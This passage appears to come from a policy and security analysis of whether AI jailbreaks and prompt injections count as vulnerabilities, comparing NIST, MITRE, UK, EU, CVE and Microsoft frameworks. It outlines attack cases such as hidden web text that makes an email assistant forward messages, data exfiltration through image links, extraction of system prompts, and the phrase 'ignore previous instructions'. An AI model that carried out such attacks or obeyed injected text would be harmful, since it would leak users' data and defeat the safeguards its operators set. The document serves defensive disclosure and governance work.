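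| Refund | Direct prompt injection, arguably a jailbreak | Misuse, and integrity if the assistant pays | LLM Prompt Injection, and AI Agent Tool Invocation and External Harms if the assistant pays |

NIST's categories of attacker goals don't separate a jailbreak that produces rude chat from one that produces dangerous biology information. Vassilev and colleagues do distinguish universal attacks from attacks that work in a single setting, but a universal jailbreak could still produce nothing worse than bad language. An organisation has to assess severity itself to tell the two cases apart.

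ATLAS can separate jailbreaks by their consequences. Its External Harms entry covers attackers who use a system to cause damage outside it, including harm to the general public. A biological attack fits this description well, but the jailbreak report only shows that the model gave dangerous answers, which nobody has used yet. MITRE also gives "the exposure of children to vulgar content" as an example of the same kind of public harm, so the entry cannot replace a severity rating.

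The email leak fits easily into both schemes. Vassilev and colleagues describe almost the same attack, in which an email assistant forwards messages to an attacker's inbox, under the heading "compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039). In ATLAS, the hidden text is an indirect prompt injection, sending the email is a tool invocation, and the result is a data leak. If the hidden text also had to get past the agent's safeguards, an analyst could also list LLM Jailbreak.

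The refund case counts as a direct prompt injection for NIST, as it does for OWASP. It is arguably a jailbreak too, because NIST's definition covers any restriction on output and doesn't mention safety. If the assistant only promised the refund, the customer's goal is best described as misuse. If it paid the refund, the customer also manipulated one of the system's tools, which Vassilev and colleagues treat as an integrity violation. In ATLAS, LLM Jailbreak applies only if the refund rule counts as a guardrail, and MITRE doesn't define "guardrail" in the entry. The loss of money is easier to classify, because External Harms has a subcategory for financial harm that includes fraud.

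## Government security guidance in the United Kingdom, the United States and Europe

NIST and MITRE describe attacks on AI systems, but companies also need to know what to do with jailbreak reports. Most government guidance on AI security is voluntary, and some of it, including the UK's main code and the European standard based on it, doesn't mention jailbreaks. British officials have separately suggested that companies handle jailbreaks, which they call "safeguard bypasses", with procedures from software security. The European Union's code for the most capable models names jailbreaks as something safety measures should withstand.

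### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on January 31, 2025. It has 13 principles for developers of AI models and for businesses that put those models into products. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the whole code is voluntary.

The code's introduction lists risks that set AI apart from other software, including indirect prompt injection and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. The code never mentions jailbreaks.

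Even so, provision 2.2 requires companies to design systems that withstand "adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". The glossary defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. A prompt that tells a chatbot to play a parrot that swears fits this definition, so the code, read literally, requires protection against jailbreaks. It's less clear that its drafters had jailbreaks in mind, because the particular attacks that provision 3.1 names are data poisoning and two methods of working out what was in a model's training data.

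The code also gives little guidance on guardrails. It defines them as any rules that limit a system's outputs and behaviour for the sake of safety, reliability, or ethical or operational guidelines, which includes both a refusal to help with weapons and a shop's refund policy. Only one provision uses the word, and it recommends that developers document their guardrails. No provision sets a standard for how well guardrails should withstand attempts to defeat them.

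Provision 6.4 requires companies to publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy. The UK government doesn't define "vulnerability" in the code or specify what the policy must cover. A company could therefore meet this requirement with a policy that excludes every jailbreak. A researcher challenging that company under provision 6.4 would first have to show that a jailbreak is a vulnerability, which is disputed.

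Provision 3.2 could help more because it requires a developer that can't resolve an AI security threat to tell the businesses that run systems on its model, which must then tell their users. A business that learns a known jailbreak still works might add a filter to catch the output. However, the duty covers only security threats, so a developer that regards jailbreaks as a safety matter could decide it doesn't have to report them.

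The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned the British code into a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted a revised version as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on December 8, 2025. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) repeats the provisions described above almost word for word, along with the definitions of adversarial attacks and guardrails. Like the British code, it doesn't mention jailbreaks or define "vulnerability".

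A European Standard has a more formal status than a national code. ETSI gave national standards bodies until September 30, 2026 to adopt this one and withdraw any standard that conflicts with it. Companies still don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires it. ETSI also refers readers to a companion document on assessing whether a system conforms. The standard doesn't specify whether "adversarial attacks" include jailbreaks, so an assessor who uses the companion document on a chatbot will have to decide.

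### Jailbreaking as a safety risk in the UK guide

The guide that accompanies the British code gives a better idea of how officials classify jailbreaks. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos, wrote it for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Officials from the department and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed each version.

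Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* is meant to protect people from attacks on confidentiality, integrity or availability. He excludes misuse of AI systems, such as using them for misinformation or cyberattacks. But he adds that security underpins safety, so some security controls will also reduce misuse, including monitoring, access controls and rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send.

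Such controls could slow down someone searching for a jailbreak by trial and error, which may take hundreds of attempts. They would do less against someone who copies a universal jailbreak from a website and needs only a few messages to use it.

In his security guide, Sotiropoulos says that engineers who build a chatbot on another company's model should learn to check its inputs for prompt injection. He says the supplier's engineers should also learn design techniques for "LLM specific safety risks (e.g., model jailbreaking)". OWASP divides the work in much the same way but lists jailbreaks among security risks, whereas Sotiropoulos calls them a safety risk.

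Sotiropoulos's definition of prompt injection makes this hard to sustain. He writes that an attacker exploits "a vulnerability in AI models by using prompts that produce unintended or ...". Almost every jailbreak fits this definition, and he includes prompt injection among the threats the guide covers. The guide therefore covers the biology jailbreak as a prompt injection but excludes it as misuse. A company that followed the guide could justify sending the report to either its security team or its safety team.

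### Safeguard bypass programmes

The NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, address jailbreak reports more directly in *From bugs to bypasses*, a blog post AISI published on September 2, 2025. The post considers how far cyber security methods can reduce the risks of generative AI. As a blog post, it does not commit either body to a policy or place any duty on developers.

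Its authors are Kate S, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, and Robert Kirk, a research scientist at AISI. According to Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they started with the Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit, the NCSC's existing advice on handling reports of software flaws. They also drew on AISI's experience judging a competition, run by the company Gray Swan, to break AI agents. They propose a Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programme, which corresponds to a vulnerability disclosure programme, and a Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programme, which corresponds to a bug bounty.

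OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched bounties of this sort. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two agencies broadly welcomed them because they thought outside reports could improve safeguards as they improve ordinary software. Kate S and Kirk hope such programmes will keep safeguards effective after a model's release. They also expect the programmes to encourage responsible disclosure and let researchers practise their skills.

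They attach several conditions, most of them familiar from bug bounties. The developer first needs mature arrangements for managing security and disclosure. Without them, Rowe reports, it might not handle the bypasses properly. Sorting and managing reports can also take a lot of staff time, so the developer should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. This should reduce the number of reports about weaknesses it already knows about.

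A programme also needs a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. Success is harder to define for jailbreaks than for most software flaws. A researcher who can read another customer's messages has clearly found a flaw, but one who gets half an answer to a chemistry question may not know whether it counts unless the developer has specified which questions qualify and how complete the answer has to be.

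Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation. An exact record is especially useful because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. With that record, the developer's staff can rerun the researcher's conversation several times, instead of trying a paraphrase once and closing the report when the model refuses.

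Kate S and Kirk are less sure about what should happen after a report comes in. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they want researchers to study, among other questions, how to judge the severity of a bypass, especially when nobody knows where the model will be used. The same jailbreak might make a homework helper swear and make a laboratory's AI assistant explain how to grow a pathogen. Their post doesn't offer a scale for judging severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise the same problem when they complain that developers grade jailbreaks by private criteria.

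They also ask how developers should mitigate the weaknesses that people find, and whether companies could work together on attacks that transfer from one model to another. Shared flaws are familiar in software security, where many products can contain the same faulty component. With a transferable jailbreak, there may be no common component to replace, and each company may have to retrain its own model or adjust its filters. Another unresolved question is how open a bypass programme should be. Publishing a jailbreak helps other developers test for it, but also shows everyone else how to use it.

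Procedures for inviting and recording reports therefore carry over most easily, but grading and repair need more work. Kate S and Kirk themselves caution that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University, told Rowe that "disclosure on its own is not enough" because defences have to keep pace with attackers.

A developer that uses the name "safeguard bypass" can give researchers a reporting channel, a tracking number and perhaps a payment without first agreeing that anything breached confidentiality, integrity or availability. But rules written for vulnerabilities don't automatically extend to bypasses, so a developer could satisfy provision 6.4 of the British code without running a bypass programme.

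### Why prompt injection may never be fixed

The NCSC is much more willing to call prompt injection a vulnerability. On December 8, 2025, it published a post by David C, its technical director for platforms research, that describes prompt injection as a new class of application vulnerability and does not mention jailbreaks.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, warns security staff not to assume that a familiar fix will turn up. His reason, like OWASP's, is that a language model doesn't separate instructions from data. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks, but he thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

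David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", an older kind of flaw in which someone without authority tricks a component that has it. A clerk with keys to the archive, for example, might fetch a confidential file for a visitor who has forged a manager's note. Programmers can fix most flaws of this kind, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises organisations to limit the damage instead, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

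The limits should come from ordinary software that applies fixed rules to what the model can do. He recommends a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email should then be able to do only what the stranger could. Lists of banned phrases are much weaker, because attackers can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. Companies should also keep logs, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and may leave failed actions in them.

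David C, like Willison, ties prompt injection to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content. Some jailbreaks fit this definition, since a customer's message to a shop's assistant could count as untrusted content. The Pig Latin limerick again falls outside it.

The confused deputy comparison is also a poor match for a jailbreak that only produces text. The recommended defence wouldn't work even if the model is treated as a deputy tricked into telling a user how to make a weapon, because a developer can't limit the model's knowledge to what each user already knows. David C estimates harm by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. Like OWASP's method, this underrates the biology jailbreak.

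He may still be right to be pessimistic about jailbreaks, because the theoretical limit on training that Vassilev and colleagues cite applies whether or not instructions are mixed with data.

### The United States

In the United States, NIST's taxonomy classes jailbreaks as a means of misuse. CISA and the National Security Agency's 2026 advice on disclosure programmes explains how to handle a report once a company has accepted it as a vulnerability. Both are voluntary, and a company that doesn't consider jailbreaks to be vulnerabilities can follow the disclosure advice without applying it to them.

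US officials have been more closely involved with safeguards in their work with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works with AI companies, has tested systems from Anthropic and OpenAI alongside Britain's AISI. AISI describes the collaboration as a way to find and fix "system vulnerabilities" and to share lessons on improving model safeguards. The companies gave AISI access to non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

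The phrase suggests that officials are comfortable using software security vocabulary for work that includes safeguards, but it isn't enough to establish a classification. AISI doesn't specify which of the weaknesses were jailbreaks and which were ordinary flaws in the surrounding software, and a two-word phrase in an announcement doesn't explain how a company should treat a report from a member of the public.

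### The EU's separation of safety and security

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

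The code has separate commitments for safety mitigations and security mitigations. Safety mitigations affect what the model does for its users. Examples are removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse certain requests. Developers who sign agree to make these measures able to withstand deliberate attacks, and the code gives jailbreaking and retraining a model to remove its safeguards as examples.

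Security mitigations protect the model itself from unauthorised access, release or theft. Stealing a trained model's weights is therefore a security breach, while persuading the model to explain how to culture a pathogen is a safety failure, even if the user has no unauthorised access.

Model theft and jailbreaks are connected, because someone with a stolen copy can remove its safeguards at leisure. But they need different measures, since locked server rooms and staff checks don't stop jailbreaks and refusal training doesn't stop theft. That is a good reason to have a separate commitment for each, which also avoids stretching "confidentiality" or "integrity" to cover an answer that the user was never supposed to receive.

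Both the EU code and the British guide therefore put jailbreaks under safety, with opposite practical results. Sotiropoulos's British guide is about security, so classifying jailbreaks as a safety risk moves them towards the edge of its scope. The EU code covers both safety and security, so developers are still responsible for jailbreaks that defeat a safety mitigation. Developers who exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes sometimes argue that jailbreaks are safety problems. That may be correct under the EU code, but it doesn't excuse a weak safeguard.

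The commitment concerns how well the safeguards work, so a developer can sign the code and still leave jailbreaks out of its bug bounty, provided it has other ways to find and fix them.

### The four sample reports

The table below shows how these texts apply to the four sample reports. The British code and the ETSI standard share a column because their relevant provisions are nearly identical.

| Report | UK code and ETSI standard | Safeguard bypass programme | EU code for advanced models |
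|---|---|---|---|
| Rude chat | Adversarial attack, on a literal reading | Accepted only if the scope includes rude language | Probably outside its systemic risks |
| Biology jailbreak | Adversarial attack, on a literal reading | Accepted if the scope includes biology, a natural choice | Failure of a safety mitigation |
| Email leak | Indirect prompt injection, made worse by excessive permissions | Better suited to ordinary vulnerability disclosure | Probably outside both commitments |
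| Refund | Adversarial attack and unintended influence over the system | Accepted only if the shop runs its own programme | Outside |

The British code lets businesses that run AI systems choose their controls according to cost and their own tolerance for risk, without distinguishing jailbreaks by their possible harm. This works reasonably well for jailbreaks that produce rude language, which mostly threatens the company's reputation, but badly for those that help with biological weapons, because the people at risk have no say in how much risk the company tolerates.

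The EU code separates the two reports. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that developers must assess, and a universal jailbreak in that area is strong evidence that a safeguard isn't robust enough. The report alone would probably not count as a "serious incident" that the developer must notify the authorities about, because the AI Act defines serious incidents by the harm they lead to, and nobody has yet used the answers.

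British guidance deals well with the email leak. Provision 2.6 of the UK code, like OWASP's advice, limits an AI system's permissions to those it needs. David C's principle leads to the same result, because the stranger who wrote the page has no right to send messages from the user's account. The EU code is much less useful here, since the attacker hasn't stolen the model and one leaked mailbox is not a systemic risk. Data protection law is more likely to apply.

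The refund is the clearest example of a confused deputy among the four. The shop's assistant has authority that the customer lacks, and the customer persuades it to use that authority. The best defence is for ordinary software to check the refund against the shop's rules before paying it, whatever the model has agreed to. Provision 9.4.1 of the code also recommends that developers check whether a model's outputs give users "unintended influence over the system". If the assistant could only promise a refund, Sotiropoulos's advice on chatbots is more relevant. He recommends that a company assess the legal and reputational risks of a chatbot that produces misleading content, and a promise the shop never meant to make is an example of such content.

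## Vulnerability registers: CVE, CWE and CERT/CC

Most government guidance leaves each company to decide whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. Security specialists keep public records of vulnerabilities, which show how they have treated jailbreaks in practice. The CVE Program gives each flaw a number so people know they are discussing the same one. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) names the types of mistake that lead to flaws. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers report flaws to vendors and publishes notes about them.

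### Whether a jailbreak can get a CVE number

A jailbreak that only produces text does no obvious damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, so it can meet the CVE definition only by violating an "explicit or implicit security policy". The CVE Program's current rules, which took effect on August 25, 2026, give three examples of a security impact: more access for an attacker, less availability, or "another violation of security policy". Harmful output isn't listed, but the third example is open-ended.

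Several rules favour the researcher. Numbering authorities, the organisations that assign CVE numbers, can't reject a flaw solely because the product uses AI. If they still can't clearly decide after a good-faith effort, they should assign a number so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. They may also recognise new types of vulnerability when attitudes change, as they did with protocols that send data unencrypted.

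Under a rule about physical attacks, breaking into a device by hand doesn't normally count as exploiting a vulnerability. But if the maker has built a defence, such as erasing the user's data after several wrong passwords, a way around that defence should count. By analogy, if a developer trains a model to refuse weapons questions and tells the public so, a way around those refusals could count as a vulnerability.

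The biggest obstacle is a rule on imperfect defences, which the programme clarified in the 2026 edition. Under this rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" way of detecting or limiting attacks should not normally count as a vulnerability. For example, nobody expects antivirus software to recognise every virus, so missing a new one doesn't prove that the software has a flaw. Refusal training and classifiers are imperfect in much the same way, so most jailbreaks probably fall under this rule.

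The rule has exceptions for a defence that is fundamentally ineffective and for one with a specific implementation flaw. A classifier that skipped any message containing a particular emoji would have a specific flaw. A universal jailbreak might show that a safeguard is fundamentally ineffective, although the developer could reply that the safeguard still stops most people. Some jailbreaks can therefore qualify, but only if someone judges that the developer's ban is a security policy and that the safeguard has failed badly enough.

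The programme has also worked on guidance for AI. In January 2025 its AI working group was drafting a position on which AI flaws should receive CVE numbers, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). By October the group had a draft playbook for companies releasing AI products, which covered prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The group told the CVE Board that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. That view fits prompt injection better than jailbreaks, which often defeat safeguards that are part of the model.

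### Who decides

The numbering authority with the most suitable scope, often the company that makes the product, decides first whether to assign a CVE number. OpenAI (2025), the authority for its own products, classifies jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses as "AI model safety vulnerabilities". Its policy excludes these from numbering and sends reports of them to other channels. Anthropic became a numbering authority on July 28, 2026, according to Callahan in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. Its scope covers the software and services it develops.

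When a flaw is already public and the developer declines to assign it a CVE number, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. This applies even if the developer has announced in advance that it won't number such flaws. If the Root decides it is one, it must direct another authority to assign the number.

If the developer accepts that an unpublished flaw is a vulnerability but chooses not to assign it a CVE ID, the researcher can ask a numbering authority of last resort to do so. If the developer decides that the flaw is not a vulnerability, the researcher has to start a dispute. A researcher who expects this decision has a reason to publish first, which is a problem when the flaw is a jailbreak that gets a model to help with dangerous biology.

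The 2026 rules also require each authority to offer a way to request a number without terms that would prevent publication. An authority that doesn't offer one loses its right to decide first. A developer therefore loses that right if its only channel for jailbreak reports is a private bounty with a non-disclosure agreement.

Public vulnerability records can show that a flaw is disputed. *CVE-2026-35021 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, marks a flaw in Anthropic's coding tool as "Disputed". That flaw is an ordinary command injection, but a numbering authority could record a contested jailbreak in the same way.

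### CERT/CC's notes on jailbreaks

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has been more willing than OpenAI to treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. In January 2025, its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) described a "jailbreak vulnerability" in one of OpenAI's models. Three months later, CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, VU#667211, on two jailbreaks that worked against several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. The note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), describes them as evidence of "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems".

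CERT/CC listed eight services as affected by the first jailbreak: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The second affected all but Meta AI. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but warned that they could help people obtain instructions on weapons, drugs, phishing and malware. It also considered the risk higher because of the number of services affected.

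CERT/CC notified most of the developers on March 6, 2025, seven weeks before publication. The note includes a statement only from DeepSeek, which said that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the researcher's example were hallucinations, so the model had leaked no real information. DeepSeek therefore considered the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", though it promised to keep improving the model's protection. DeepSeek's entry lists its status for the first jailbreak as "Not Affected", even though CERT/CC names DeepSeek among the affected services.

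CERT/CC recorded that it had received no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. This is hard to reconcile with its summary, where it reported that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. The developers may have fixed the problem without sending a statement for publication, but CERT/CC doesn't identify which ones fixed it.

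CERT/CC gave the two jailbreaks its own tracking numbers and listed no CVE number for either. The US agency CISA sponsors both the CVE Program, whose members can decline to number jailbreaks, and the notes in which CERT/CC has published jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. The note on these two jailbreaks is good evidence that security professionals can coordinate a jailbreak report across rival companies. It is weaker evidence that jailbreaks meet the CVE definition, because CERT/CC didn't argue that they do and the only developer with a published statement rejected the classification.

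### Prompt injections with CVE numbers

Several prompt injections have CVE numbers, including two that breached confidentiality. According to CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CVE-2024-3303 let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a service for managing software projects. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, exposed another person's data.

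The victim doesn't have to be another user. CVE-2024-5184, which matches an example in MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, concerns an email assistant. A malicious user could take over the service's logic and make it reveal its built-in system prompts, or run other prompts to leak sensitive data. CVE-2026-126767, a record from November 2026, is even closer to a jailbreak. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes this record, in which a logged-in user tells a monitoring product's assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its system prompt. The numbering authority rated the flaw medium severity, with a low impact on confidentiality.

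These two cases undermine the argument that a jailbreak can't be a vulnerability because it affects only the user's own session. A user who extracts a system prompt is also in their own session, and the prompt may be trivial, but the extraction matters because the developer had kept the text from the user. By contrast, a jailbreak that produces an offensive poem gives the user no access to anyone's information, because the model writes something new. DeepSeek relied on the same distinction in its statement, since a real system prompt would have been a leak.

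### The weakness behind a jailbreak

A CVE record must give the type or cause of the vulnerability, preferably with a CWE entry. The usual entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427, which covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model cannot distinguish the user's input from the developer's instructions. A company can introduce this weakness without training a model, by carelessly combining the two kinds of text.

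In its entry for CWE-1427, which covers prompt injection, MITRE warns analysts that if their main concern is jailbreaking, "the root cause might be a different weakness". It doesn't name that weakness, and it gives a similar warning about some indirect prompt injections. The consequences listed in the entry include a model using racial slurs against its designer's wishes, which is also a typical result of a jailbreak. MITRE therefore distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking by cause, even when the output is the same.

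In *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (April 2026), MITRE's CWE team grouped the weaknesses most relevant to AI. Four are specific to AI, and none is named for jailbreaking. One, CWE-1426, covers a product that doesn't adequately check a model's output against its security, content or privacy policy. An analyst could use it for a chatbot with no output filter, but it describes a fault in the product around the model and does little to explain why the model failed to refuse.

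MITRE acknowledges that separating attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses is still difficult. A CWE entry has to name the mistake that made an attack possible, while "jailbreak" names the attack itself. For the Pig Latin limerick, that mistake might be refusal training that covered too few languages. CWE 5.0 followed on October 28, 2026 with 16 new weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), but the warning about jailbreaking stayed in CWE-1427.

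### Practical obstacles

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues generally against assigning CVE numbers to jailbreaks. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is still applying its parameters as trained, so the fault lies in the application that failed to detect or limit hostile input. It compares the model to a database that correctly runs a query that a badly written application should have blocked. NVIDIA also thinks a CVE number should help people find and fix a problem in one particular model, whereas all models are susceptible to hostile prompts. It makes a possible exception for a model that someone deliberately poisoned in training, because the poisoned file is a specific item that people can track.

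The comparison with a database is weaker when the developer has trained the model to refuse, because a jailbreak then means that a safeguard has failed, even if the model's calculations are correct. NVIDIA's argument is also compatible with assigning a CVE number to the product instead of the model. ChatGPT, for example, is an application, and OpenAI controls both it and the model inside. NVIDIA has a stronger case against assigning CVE numbers to a susceptibility that every model shares.

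Hosted models are also awkward to describe in a CVE record. A record for ordinary software can list the affected versions and the one to install. For example, CVE-2026-123653, a prompt injection in an open-source AI tool, affects versions up to 2.52.0 and is fixed in 2.53.0. A developer can change a hosted model overnight, and its users have nothing to install. OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities of any kind on its own servers, and concentrates on software that it distributes.

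Hosted services such as Microsoft 365 Copilot receive CVE numbers, and the CVE Program has a tag for records in which every affected product is a hosted service. Its rules allow a record to identify a product by date as well as by version. The rules therefore allow developers to number flaws on their own servers, and those that don't have chosen not to.

The current rules don't exclude jailbreaks for lacking a discrete patch either, because authorities should assign CVE numbers whether or not a fix exists. NVD's *Vulnerabilities* still quotes the older, code-based definition, which may partly explain why people expect a patch. Deciding how many numbers to assign is harder. The rules give separate numbers to flaws that developers can fix independently, and someone can reword a jailbreak endlessly. The rules also recommend separate numbers for products that don't share the vulnerable code.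 On a strict reading, the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's note could have needed as many as 15 numbers, one for each affected service.

Results also vary between runs. MITRE advises developers to repeat each test several times, and to test again whenever they change the model. People reporting jailbreaks could do the same, and give a success rate instead of a single screenshot. Under the CVE rules, "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists is enough. Showing that a fix has worked is harder, because a model that refuses ten times in a row may still answer on the eleventh attempt.

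The most dangerous jailbreaks are also hard to register because developers may want to keep them secret. A CVE number requires at least one public source about the specific flaw. The source needn't contain the prompt, but a developer can't give a CVE number to a biology jailbreak it wants to keep entirely confidential. The identifiers that British officials propose for safeguard bypass programmes don't require public disclosure.

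### Changes in 2026

Much of the CVE Program's recent work on AI concerns flaws that AI finds in other software. At a conference in April 2026, a CISA official said that AI companies should be better represented in the programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. In July, the CVE Program (2026) held a forum that dealt with the extra work AI-generated reports create.

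The programme has also designed a six-month pilot in which leading AI companies can assign CVE numbers to flaws they discover in others' products. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* excludes products whose maker is itself a numbering authority. Anthropic therefore couldn't use the pilot to assign a number to a ChatGPT jailbreak that OpenAI had declined to number.

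The Cloud Security Alliance's CSAI Foundation became a CVE numbering authority in April. *CSAI Is Now Issuing CVEs for MCP Servers* (Dumbris, 2026) describes it as the first whose scope is specifically AI infrastructure. That scope includes MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools and data. This should help researchers who find flaws in the software around a model, but not necessarily those who find a jailbreak of the model itself.

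### The four sample reports

Applying the CVE rules to the four sample reports gives the following results.

| Report | Impact under the CVE definition | Likely to qualify for a CVE number? |
|---|---|---|
| Rude chat | None, unless a rule about language is a security policy | No |
| Biology jailbreak | Violation of a security policy, if the ban on such answers is one | Arguable |
| Email leak | Loss of confidentiality | Yes |
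| Refund | Loss of integrity if the assistant pays | Possibly, if the fault is in the product |

There is a better case for calling the biology jailbreak a vulnerability than the rude chat, because the jailbreak defeats a safeguard across a whole set of questions. Its greater danger matters only after someone has decided that it is a vulnerability. The rules then recommend disclosing it and assigning it a number if it could cause significant harm.

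The email leak resembles the GitLab flaw and EchoLeak, and easily meets the definition of a vulnerability. It might still not get a number if the agent runs entirely on the servers of a company with a policy like OpenAI's. A missing number is therefore poor evidence that a flaw isn't a vulnerability.

Whether the refund case should get a CVE number depends largely on whose mistake it was. If a company sells the assistant to many shops and its design lets customers trigger payments without a check, the other shops could learn of the flaw from a CVE record. If one shop gave its own assistant too much authority, that shop can correct the setting, and a public record would do little for anyone else. An assistant that only promised the refund has changed no accounts, so the customer would have to show that the refund rule was a security policy.

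## Microsoft: severity by consequence, with harmful content listed separately

The CVE Program leaves vendors to judge whether a jailbreak breaches a security policy. Microsoft, which sells AI assistants under the name Copilot, has published detailed rules for judging this for its own products. It rates an attack on a model by what the attacker can do to other users' data and accounts. If the attack only changes what the model writes, Microsoft treats it as a "content-related issue", which it assesses separately and doesn't rate for severity.

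### The security ratings

Microsoft's classification defines prompt injection as the ability to inject instructions that cause unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact", and rates its severity by that impact. The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles reports of flaws, uses the classification as a guideline and also considers how easy an attack is to carry out.

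| What the attacker can do | Rating |
|---|---|
| Take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no interaction by the user | Critical |
| Do the same, but only if the user does something, such as clicking | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the output | Content-related issue |

Microsoft (2025) describes two ways of stealing data that show the difference between the first two rows. In one, hidden text on a web page makes an assistant display an image from the attacker's server, with the user's private data written into the image's address. The browser requests the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker. In the other, the assistant displays a link with the data in its address, and the data leaks only if the user clicks. The first would be Critical and the second Important, even though the injection can be identical.

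Microsoft's ratings of real flaws broadly follow this pattern. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describes an injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could disclose information but required user action, and Microsoft rated it Important. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain* reports on three fairly minor flaws that together let an attacker steal data through Copilot. Microsoft rated the combination Critical, which makes sense if the rating depends on what the whole attack achieves. On December 5, Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported zero-click data theft from Copilot, which would belong in the same row.

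Microsoft classifies extracting a system prompt as "Not in scope", however confidential the prompt is. This is stricter than the numbering authority that gave a similar flaw in a monitoring product a CVE number and a medium rating. Developers who follow Microsoft's rule have to assume that users can read the system prompt, so they have to keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

Researchers don't always accept Microsoft's boundary. TecnetOne, a security company, describes one such dispute. A researcher named Russell argued that users' ability to push Copilot past its intended limits was a security concern, but Microsoft rejected the reports because the effects stayed in the user's own session and nobody had gained unauthorised data or privileges. The two sides seem to have agreed about what Copilot did, so better evidence wouldn't have settled the dispute.

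### The list of content-related issues

Microsoft's second list covers harmful output. It classifies each kind of content as in or out of scope for investigation, but doesn't assign any of it a severity rating such as Critical, Important or Low.

The list has separate entries for biological and similar weapons and for a category called "Malicious Uses". One condition for "Malicious Uses" is that the information isn't readily available to the public. A jailbreak that produces unpublished working instructions might meet this condition, but one that summarizes an encyclopedia article on lock-picking probably wouldn't. Microsoft also weighs factors such as the depth of the response, so a vague paragraph counts for less than a detailed procedure.

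These conditions address the common complaint that jailbreak reports show a model repeating what anyone could find with a search engine. They also make reports harder to assess. To decide whether an answer about a pathogen goes beyond public knowledge, an assessor has to know both the biology and the published literature, and most security staff don't. The researcher may lack this knowledge too, and checking whether the instructions work would be dangerous and possibly illegal.

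The division between the lists matches the one in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), where Microsoft's AI red team sorts the effects of attacks into security and safety. Security includes stolen data and prompt injection, while safety covers illegal and harmful content such as hate speech. A prompt injection that makes a model write hate speech therefore uses a security technique to cause a safety harm, and in Microsoft's classification the harm determines where the report goes.

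### How the classification changed

Before chatbots were common, Microsoft's guide to sorting reports about machine learning already included "neural net reprogramming", the use of a crafted query to make a system do a task its creator didn't intend (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019). The example was a face recognition service that outsiders used to make deepfakes. Microsoft classed this as "an abuse/account takedown scenario", so the main remedy was to act against the account.

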